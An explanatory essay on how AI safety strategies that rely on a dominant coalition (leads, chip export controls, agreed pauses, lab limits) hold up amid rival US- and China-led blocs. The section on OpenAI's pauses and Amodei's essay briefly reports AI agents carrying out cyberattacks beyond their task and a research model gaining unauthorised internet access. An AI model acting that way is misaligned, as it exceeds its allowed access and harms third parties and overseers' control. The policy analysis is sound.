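# AI safety strategies that assume a dominant coalition, and how they fare in a world of rival blocs

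## Dominant coalitions, blocs and the assumptions at issue

AI safety strategies are plans for keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Some are technical and concern how to train or monitor a model. Others are political and concern who builds the most capable systems, how fast they go and who can make them stop. Many of the political plans assume that a country or group of countries leads in the technology, controls the chips, sets the tests or can punish those who refuse to go along. Since late 2025 the United States and China have each gathered partners into separate AI groupings, so it matters how much of each plan would still work if that assumption is false.

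A *dominant coalition* is a group of states or firms strong enough to set rules for AI that others cannot ignore or escape. A world is *unipolar* if one state or coalition is dominant, and *multipolar* if there are several powers and none can bind the others. Dominance can be partial. A coalition may own the only factories for advanced chips but have no say over the safety tests a rival runs. A *two-power agreement* is a deal between the United States and China, which cannot dictate to each other but together would dominate everyone else. A *bloc* is a group of countries that share chips, AI models, standards and rules among themselves and restrict exchange with other groups. *Fragmentation* is the separation of supply chains, models, standards and rules into such blocs. It comes in degrees, and one part can separate before another. For example, two blocs might make their own chips but still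 download each other's models.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom largely introduced the contrast between one centre of power and several into AI writing. His 2006 essay *What Is a Singleton?* defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he asked whether the first project to build an AI far more capable than people would gain enough of an advantage to form a singleton, and he treated multipolar outcomes separately. A dominant coalition is much weaker than a singleton because it has rivals and can lose its position. Some writers hold that several powers would be safer than one, but whether dominance is desirable is a separate question from whether a plan depends on it.

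### What a strategy can take from dominance

The simplest advantage to consider is a *lead*, the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead in capability. The leader can use that time for safety work. A developer with a nine-month lead could pause capability work for six months and still be ahead, provided that the follower did not speed up by copying it. Two developers who are level have no lead to use in this way.

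A coalition may also hold a *chokepoint*, a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few firms that they can cut others off. Advanced chips are the usual example, because training and running large models takes a great deal of *compute*, or processing power. The coalition can use a chokepoint to slow a rival without the rival's consent, or attach conditions to a sale, such as security standards for the data centre that houses the chips.

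Control of the chip supply also provides information needed for *verification*, the means by which parties check that others keep to an agreement. Verification starts from records of how many advanced chips exist, who bought them and where they are now. If one supply chain makes nearly all of these chips, its sales records give a rough count of the chips and their buyers. If a rival has its own factories, inspectors need either its cooperation or another source of information about the chips it makes.

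Limits on AI also need a shared standard for judging danger. Many proposed rules for *frontier models*, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, take the form "add safeguards, or stop, once a model can do X", where X might be giving real help with a biological weapon. Two governments can agree to such a rule and still disagree about whether a given model has reached X. Several countries have set up *evaluation institutes*, public bodies that test models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. A dominant coalition can settle disagreements among these institutes by making its own test a condition of access to its market, whereas blocs of equal power have to negotiate a common test.

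Some parties will refuse to take part, including governments that sign no agreement and developers that publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A coalition with control over chips, cloud services or markets can put those who refuse at a disadvantage. Where no one has such control, refusing may be an advantage, since the refuser can carry on while everyone else holds back.

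The main families of strategy depend on these five things to different degrees. In the table, "needs" means the plan stops working without the item, and "helps" means the plan works less well without it.

| Strategy | Lead | Chokepoint | Records | Shared yardstick | Hold over refusers | Who has to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader slows down alone | needs | helps | helps | no | no | one coalition |
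| Export controls on chips | no | needs | helps | no | needs | one coalition |
| Pause agreed by the US and China | no | helps | needs | needs | needs | the two together |
| Common safety testing | no | no | no | needs | helps | one coalition, or nobody if rivals accept the same tests |
| Precautions each rival takes for itself | no | no | no | no | no | nobody |

One way to test any of these plans is to remove the assumption of dominance and see which step fails first. Under export controls, for example, a government can keep refusing to sell chips to a rival that has learned to make its own. The step that fails is the next one, in which the refusal is supposed to leave the rival with less compute. Knowing this, a defender of the policy can investigate an answerable question, whether the rival's chips are good enough and numerous enough to matter. The general complaint that the world has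 become multipolar doesn't identify what to investigate.

The test also separates plans that need a single dominant power from plans that need joint dominance. Most proposals for a pause in AI development assume that the United States and China stop together, so they are not strictly unipolar. Neither power has to outrank the other, and the United States could sign even if it had no lead. But the two must be dominant enough together to keep everyone else from overtaking them during the pause. A world of two cohesive blocs might even suit such a deal, since each leader could answer for its own members. A third strong bloc would undermine it, as would two blocs so loose that their leaders could not bind their members.

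### How far blocs have formed

Stephen Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* (2025), published in *International Organization*, argues that the digital economy is breaking up into "techno-blocs", coalitions that coordinate control over key AI inputs while excluding others. In his account, a handful of companies control what advanced AI depends on (Nvidia alone supplies 92 percent of the graphics processors in data centres, by a figure he cites), and they use licences and proprietary software to decide who gets access and on what terms. The World Trade Organization and similar bodies have rules to discipline states but few that reach these companies. Governments respond unilaterally with export controls, data-localization rules and bans on foreign platforms. But compute, talent, energy and capital are spread across the world, so even the strongest states need partners, and they bring the companies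 into the partnership.

States enter these arrangements from different positions. In Weymouth's account, the United States and China both try to secure the inputs for themselves and keep them from rivals. China also builds abroad, and he cites a count of 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries. The European Union has few leading AI firms, but it requires companies that sell to Europeans to comply with its law. Smaller states trade what they have, as the United Arab Emirates did after the Biden administration put it in a restrictive tier of its chip-export rules. In 2025 the Emirates agreed to adopt American security standards, and offered finance and cheap energy, in return for leading Nvidia chips.

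The essay works from cases and does not measure how far trade or research has separated. Its account of the causes also looks incomplete, since the American chip controls of October 2022 restricted China but did little to curb Nvidia's power over everyone else. For safety plans, the causes matter less than two features of the blocs. First, companies remain independent centres of power inside them, so a government may promise restraint that it has trouble delivering. Second, a state can belong to several blocs, joining one for compute and another for energy or common regulation. France promotes a sovereign "third way" in AI with data centres that an Emirati fund helps to finance, and Germany is building a sovereign system for its public services on OpenAI's technology. Such techno-blocs are much more porous than blocs that restrict exchange with one another.

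The clearest American-led example is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, according to *Pax Silica timeline* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India joined in February 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature in June. By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories. One stated purpose is to "reduce coercive dependencies", and Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* interprets the unnamed source of coercion as China.

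In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers the initiative worthwhile but records complaints that it is non-binding and unfocused, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other participants went further with the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). China's Science and Technology Daily nonetheless accused the ten of forming an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).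 The ten are well under half of Pax Silica's membership, so a tighter core may be forming inside a loose association, though it is too early to tell.

China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of that month, including Iran, Viet Nam, Georgia and Tanzania, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

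WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026). President Xi Jinping had announced in July that the organization existed, but the legal and practical work of setting it up has lagged behind. China's legislature ratified the agreement only on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions briefly. The spokesman presented the ratification as China taking the lead, and said China would now work to get the organization physically running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South.

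In *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, Yurieva observes that the American grouping organizes infrastructure and the Chinese one governance, and allows that some countries may join both. The EU's position is already awkward. It signed the Pax Silica declaration weeks after adopting a package of measures for its own technological sovereignty, while Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has denounced digital sovereignty as "backward and counterproductive". Yurieva thinks the EU will most likely stay inside Pax Silica and keep regulating AI by itself. If so, Washington could not count on speaking for Europe in a two-power agreement.

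Safety is not the main purpose of either WAICO or Pax Silica. WAICO's founding agreement mentions it among other aims. Under Pax Silica, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate statement in June 2026 committing them to favor pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Of the five things a safety strategy may rely on dominance to provide, Pax Silica is mostly relevant to the chokepoint. Its members could use their position in the chip supply chain to enforce limits on frontier models, but they have organized to secure supply, which sometimes conflicts with that goal.

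### Convergence on paper

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) describes a Cambridge research project that analysed a decade of policy documents, 1,041 in total, from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD, NATO, the African Union and the G20. The bodies had arrived at much the same priorities but disagreed over mechanisms. The shared priorities were accountability for algorithms, data protection, help for workers, security cooperation, and uses of AI in health and climate policy. The researchers had expected the institutions to split along geopolitical lines under pressure from the US-China contest.

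Turobov's main example is transparency. APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, emphasizes having human officials authorize a system before it is used. The Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants citizens to know when an AI system affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. The G20 settles for common principles that each member applies in its own way. Turobov regards these approaches as "functionally equivalent" because each lets people examine and contest a decision, and he concludes that cooperation does not need uniform rules or a single authority to impose them. He also expects this kind of agreement to last longer than a negotiated one, because it grew out of shared problems and does not depend on diplomatic goodwill.

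If Turobov is right, part of the yardstick could exist without a dominant coalition, but his evidence is limited. His article gives the number of documents but does not explain how the team coded them or what would have counted as divergence. The convergence may also owe more to borrowing than he allows, since he reports that the OECD's 2019 principles had become a baseline that the G20 endorsed by 2024. Policy documents record what governments will publicly support, which can stay the same while their chips and models diverge. Weymouth and Turobov could both be right, because they are describing different things.

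For frontier AI, the larger difficulty is that the list of priorities omits dangerous-capability thresholds and limits on compute. A common commitment to accountability does not specify when a developer should stop training. Governments may not be in a hurry to fill this gap. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in the consultations before the UN's AI dialogue in summer 2026, most groups of participants ranked safety first, while governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first.

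## Using a technological lead to slow down alone

A country that uses part of its lead for safety work doesn't need its rivals to agree, which makes the plan attractive when blocs distrust one another. But the lead has to be long enough for the safety work, and rivals have to take a while to catch up once the leader stops.

### The lead as a buffer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defended versions of this idea since 2024. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) described an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals were better off giving up the competition. The essay did not propose slowing down. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*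 (2025), Amodei wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have the most capable models.

A few months later, *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) argued that democracies with a clear lead could use part of it to make AI safer through interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. Amodei feared that this research would mature too late, and he believed that well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years.

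Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) goes further and calls for slower progress now. One reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The other is an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, continues with common limits for companies in democratic countries, and ends with whatever coordination authoritarian governments will accept. Amodei expects the American lead to survive these measures. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

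Other writers share the reasoning. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks" and to gain leverage in negotiations. Anthropic, in a 2026 essay on where the two countries might stand in 2028, bases its confidence on the democracies' large advantage in compute. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts that advantage at about ten to one, and estimates that current safety proposals would set America back perhaps 1 or 2 percent in the race.

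Even a small lead is enough if safety slows the leader that little, but the argument is harder to make if safety requires the leader to stop or nearly stop. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that very low risk would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is much shorter. Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. A lead might be long enough if alignment takes a year to solve, but no plausible chip policy would create a long enough lead if it takes ten.

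### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

A country has to build a lead before it can use it to slow down, and building it may provoke the race that makes safety work urgent. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead helps a company pull others towards good practices but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic's racing induces others to race and the safety standards it pulls them towards are inadequate. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, and says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

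The September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). This reaction is evidence of how Beijing receives an offer to slow down when it comes with an embargo. But it is weak evidence that American policy makes Chinese developers go faster, since they have commercial reasons to build better models whatever Washington does.

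The objection is stronger when applied to the leader's own politics. A government that has justified years of spending by the danger of losing to China will struggle to stop when its lead is most valuable. The leader's progress also speeds up its followers, even if their intentions don't change, because they learn from what it does.

### How long a follower takes to catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan builds a model around this last effect. The paper is mainly about whether two powers can sustain an agreed pause, but it begins with a leader who stops alone. Gan measures capability on a single scale and calls the distance between leader and follower the gap, *G*. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, *a*. *Diffusion*, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leader to followers, closes a fixed share of the gap each month,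 *δ*. The follower's speed is therefore *a* + *δG*.

Suppose the leader halts. The gap now shrinks at the follower's full speed, but as it shrinks there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down. Near the end only its own research carries it forward. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the *catch-up time*, the number of months a follower needs to reach a leader who has stopped:

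*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δG* / *a*

The quantity *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader until then, the lead in months was *G* / (*a* + *δG*). Catch-up time divided by the lead is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*. This is greater than 1 whenever there is any copying, so a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead in months.

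Gan's main case assumes a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress and closes about 13 percent of the gap each month. The 80 percent depends on the lead and catch-up time, which are judgments Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. With the same catch-up time, diffusion's share would be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

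Gan does not calculate the catch-up time for a shorter lead with *a* and *δ* unchanged, but the formulas allow it. A three-month lead makes *u* about 0.66 and the catch-up time about 3.8 months, less than a third of the time for a six-month lead. This assumes that both sides were moving at the same speed before the halt, which here implies a slower leader than in the six-month case. If a fast leader's margin has instead just narrowed from six months to three, the gap is half as wide, *u* is about 2, and the follower needs about eight months.

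A leader can also slow down without halting. In the model, the follower never overtakes a leader who moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. This minimum speed is about a fifth of the leader's previous speed with a six-month lead, and about three fifths with a three-month lead (in the 3.8-month case). A leader moving this slowly stays ahead, but its lead shrinks towards zero, leaving almost no time to respond if something goes wrong.

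Fragmentation could lengthen or shorten the time a follower needs to catch up. Separate blocs share fewer methods and staff, which slows the follower, but a follower that can no longer copy has more reason to invest in its own research, which speeds it up. In Gan's main case, a 10 percent cut in either copying or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months to catch-up time, so a separation that reduced copying by a tenth and raised the follower's research by a tenth would change very little. At the extreme, a follower that copies nothing and still keeps pace catches up in exactly the length of the lead, so a self-sufficient rival threatens this plan more than a dependent one that is equally far behind.

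### Domestic limits that raise global risk

Gan then adds risk to the model and lets both countries speed up as AI helps with research. The simulation runs from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get there and has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on the way, not counting any risk from the follower. Gan tests various limits on the leader while the follower keeps racing.

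Two of the limits reduce risk on the leader's side but raise it globally. A risk ceiling makes the leader slow down just enough to keep its monthly risk under a set level, and moves the freed compute into safety research. A delay rule makes researchers use an AI model from some months earlier, so that each new model cannot immediately help build the next. On the leader's side alone, the ceiling cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the delay rule cuts it to 68 percent. Once the follower is included, the global probability rises from 80 percent in an open race to 97 percent under the ceiling and 87 percent under the delay rule.

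| What the leader does while the follower races | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months, continuing safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Gives 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Raises safety to 25% of compute, at customers' expense | 57% | 99% |
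| Delays using new models in research | 87% | 97% |
| Caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling and the delay rule backfire because they hold the leader back mostly near the end, when its models are most capable and most dangerous. The follower uses those months to pull nearly level, so two countries have highly dangerous systems instead of one. The leader stays in first place throughout, but the share of the global risk that comes from the follower's side rises from 13 points to 47 under the ceiling and to 36 under the delay rule. Fixed shares of compute do better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

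The two columns of results make different assumptions about what happens after one country finishes. In the first, the danger from both countries ends at that point, for instance because the winner intervenes against the other's systems. In the second, the follower carries on to the end, and a year's halt by the leader lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The ceiling and the delay rule are also no longer worse than racing in the second column, since almost every outcome is bad. The buffer strategy therefore relies on dominance both for the lead and for the power to make the rival safe after winning. Safety research that the follower adopts can partly replace that power. If the follower takes up half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls from 94 to 47 percent.

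Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only the last three months at full speed. The ceiling holds the leader back in that same half, so a different assumption could change the ranking. The percentages are no basis for policy, but the warning that a domestic rule can look good only because the calculation leaves out the rival seems much more robust.

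### Measured leads in late 2026

No leading country has stopped, so nobody has measured how long a rival would take to catch up. Researchers have instead estimated the size of the lead, mostly by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the United States and China, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but it leaves out anything either country has not released.

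Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists several of the group's own estimates. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. It equated the four-month lag with the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on a general index of capability. In cybersecurity, it found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

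The British government's AI Security Institute also tests cyber abilities, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see or train on. Comparing countries directly, Brookings puts China's top models "several months or more" behind.

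These estimates disagree by a factor of about three, which greatly affects catch-up time. With *a* and *δ* as in Gan's main case, and both sides moving at the same speed before the halt, the catch-up time is less than four months for a three-month lead and about twenty months for a seven-month lead. A government could not responsibly plan a halt using such uncertain figures. All the estimates fall well short of the one or two years that Amodei hoped for in 2025, although the American companies' unreleased models may make the true lead somewhat longer. A few months would still be enough for a serious round of testing before each major release.

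### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI halted parts of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs, for at least two weeks over safety concerns. Forkast reported that the company also put its largest planned training run on hold, and called this the first time a frontier developer had stopped its biggest training effort on safety grounds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that unreleased models had shown "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

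The pause came with new monitoring rules. According to Fortune (2026), automated tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. A research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

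These pauses show that a leading developer will stop for a week or two when its own models' behaviour alarms it. They show little about a national lead, because OpenAI's nearest competitors are American. In August, Axios reported, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, and it did not stop. The American lead over China is that of whichever American company is in front, so a company that stops alone gives up its position and barely slows the frontier. The companies have to slow down together to use the national lead.

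### Limits agreed among the labs

OpenAI made a proposal of this kind in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Companies would commit not to pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a particular milestone. Stanciuc (2026) reported the idea on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued more broadly for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grows.

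Within days, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published Anthropic's own figures for loss, the logarithm of perplexity. But he considers loss a poor basis for a limit if used alone. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, and companies that had reached the limit would put more effort into that stage, which might be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief notes that, in Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, because o1 gained its advantage after the stage that loss measures.

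It is unclear whether Chinese companies would take part. Altman and Brockman call their principle a commitment that "every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Read literally, that includes DeepSeek and the makers of Kimi. But if each company checks only its own code against the limit, neither country can tell whether the other's companies have passed it. Kaplan favours embedding evaluators in each company, but the leading developers in either country seem unlikely to give the other's evaluators the access an employee has. Amodei does not expect them to, and limits the agreement among companies to democratic countries, leaving governments to deal with China. Amodei notes that even among companies in democratic countries, some forms of coordination raise legal problems and would need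 government support.

If only American companies join, their agreement is a unilateral slowdown by a coalition, and Gan's catch-up time applies to it. They would reach each limit first and wait there for progress in monitoring that nobody can schedule. If the Chinese companies caught up before the monitoring milestone was met, the Americans would have to break the limit or let them pass. Chinese participation would remove that dilemma, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, as a plan to preserve the American lead would.

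## Export controls on chips when a rival builds its own

Export controls on chips don't require China's agreement, and Amodei's plan to slow down while ahead relies on them. How well they work once China makes its own chips depends on what the coalition is using them to achieve.

### Why compute looked governable

Training a frontier model takes methods, data, skilled people and compute. Methods and data are very easy to copy, and people can carry what they know across a border. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them, stop them at customs and find out who bought them. A large training run needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips, which use so much electricity that the site is hard to hide.

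Very few firms can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them. TSMC prints the finest features with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each chip also contains *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A coalition of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could block a country's access to the best chips at any of these stages.

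*Compute governance* means steering AI development by controlling the hardware it depends on. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay critical of the policy, the idea spread among AI safety researchers before governments took it up. The researchers first worried about misuse by anyone, including terrorists. In 2021 and 2022 the focus shifted to China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration banned exports to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. American and allied controls also cover the most advanced chipmaking equipment.

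### Denial and conditional supply

Refusing to sell a rival chips, or the tools to make them, is *denial*. Selling to anyone who accepts certain rules is *conditional supply*.

In October 2024 an American programme for approved foreign customers began to admit data centres, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Data centres that met strict standards of physical security and cybersecurity could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have gone much further. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. According to the firm's summary, buyers who accepted safety and security measures would have had access to the best American models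 and to large clusters of chips. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

Denying chips to a rival can still work after it starts making its own, if those chips are worse or scarcer. Conditional supply works only on a rival that buys from the shared supply chain. Suppose Washington made every buyer of Nvidia chips test its models for dangerous biological knowledge before release. An Emirati company training on Nvidia chips would have to comply, but a Chinese company training on Huawei chips would not. If Huawei had chips to spare, the Emirati company could switch suppliers and skip the tests too.

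Denying a rival chips also undermines conditional supply over time, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own. How soon China can make them depends largely on Huawei and its suppliers.

### How much Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's chip output in 2026 from the supply of memory. It estimated how much memory Huawei could get from Chinese manufacturers, stockpiles and smugglers, and which of Huawei's Ascend chips each kind of memory would fit. It then multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated speed relative to Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. This gives a total in *H100-equivalents*, a unit for comparing chips of different speeds.

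| Ascend chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower, more plentiful memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia (1.5 million against 5.9 million), and its average chip has about a seventh of the rated speed. In H100-equivalents, Huawei makes 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, it reaches only 6 percent.

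Much of this output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By Epoch AI's figures, chips that use it make up a third of Huawei's units in 2026 and a little over two fifths of its compute. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of HBM before American controls on it took effect around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in volume. Huawei designed the 950PR around this shortage. The chip handles the stage in which a model reads its input, which requires a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data to and from memory.

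| Scenario | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with smuggled HBM at ten times the Chinese supply | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The large smuggling scenario would cost over $40 billion. Epoch AI calls it implausible but included it to show that more memory alone would not let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much compute overall. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times as its chips improve,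 so the overall gap only halves, to about 100 times.

Things could change after 2030. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC cannot make transistors much smaller, so Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, which it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use this technique should arrive in 2030, and for 2031 Huawei is aiming at the density of a much more advanced process. Export controls do not cover most of the tools that bond the layers. The difficulty is yield, the share of chips that work. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect rate where 70 percent of phone-sized dies work, about 12 percent of very large dies would work, and about 1 percent of stacks of two very large dies. Nvidia will probably stack its own processors in 2028, starting from denser circuits than Huawei's.

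These estimates use H100-equivalents, which measure only rated arithmetic. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, where Epoch AI puts its Chinese-supplied output at 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. But Huawei's software is less mature, which makes its chips less useful than their ratings suggest. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI infers them from unusual revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. The study also compares only Huawei and Nvidia, leaving out other Chinese chip designers and the chips Google makes for itself. Still, errors of this kind would have to be enormous to eliminate a 25-fold gap.

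McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, forecast that Huawei would have 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 even on aggressive assumptions. One of those assumptions was that Huawei would make 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates at the time. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made that many. Huawei therefore grew faster than in McGuire's central case but still gained little ground, because Nvidia grew too.

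For safety, a rival's absolute amount of compute may matter more than its ratio to the leader's. McGuire put the largest data centre then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, at the equivalent of about 275,000 H200 chips, which have roughly the same arithmetic speed as H100s. Huawei's output in 2026 is about three times that. If China concentrated even part of it, it could train very capable models, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. China's best models are already only months behind, so copying, older Nvidia chips and rented ones seem to make up for much of the shortfall. Export controls can leave a rival with fewer experiments and fewer running copies of a model, but they can't reliably keep it below a particular level of danger.

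### Huawei's growth inside China

Huawei looks far stronger when judged by its sales in China. It expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed orders. Nvidia's share of China's market for AI processors was 66 percent in 2024, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that it had fallen to zero. DeepSeek optimized its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips.

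Huawei can dominate the Chinese market now that Nvidia has left and still supply only a small share of the world's compute. The chip shortage helps Huawei's sales. Prices for its 950PR rose by about 20 percent as demand exceeded supply, and Chinese buyers have few alternatives.

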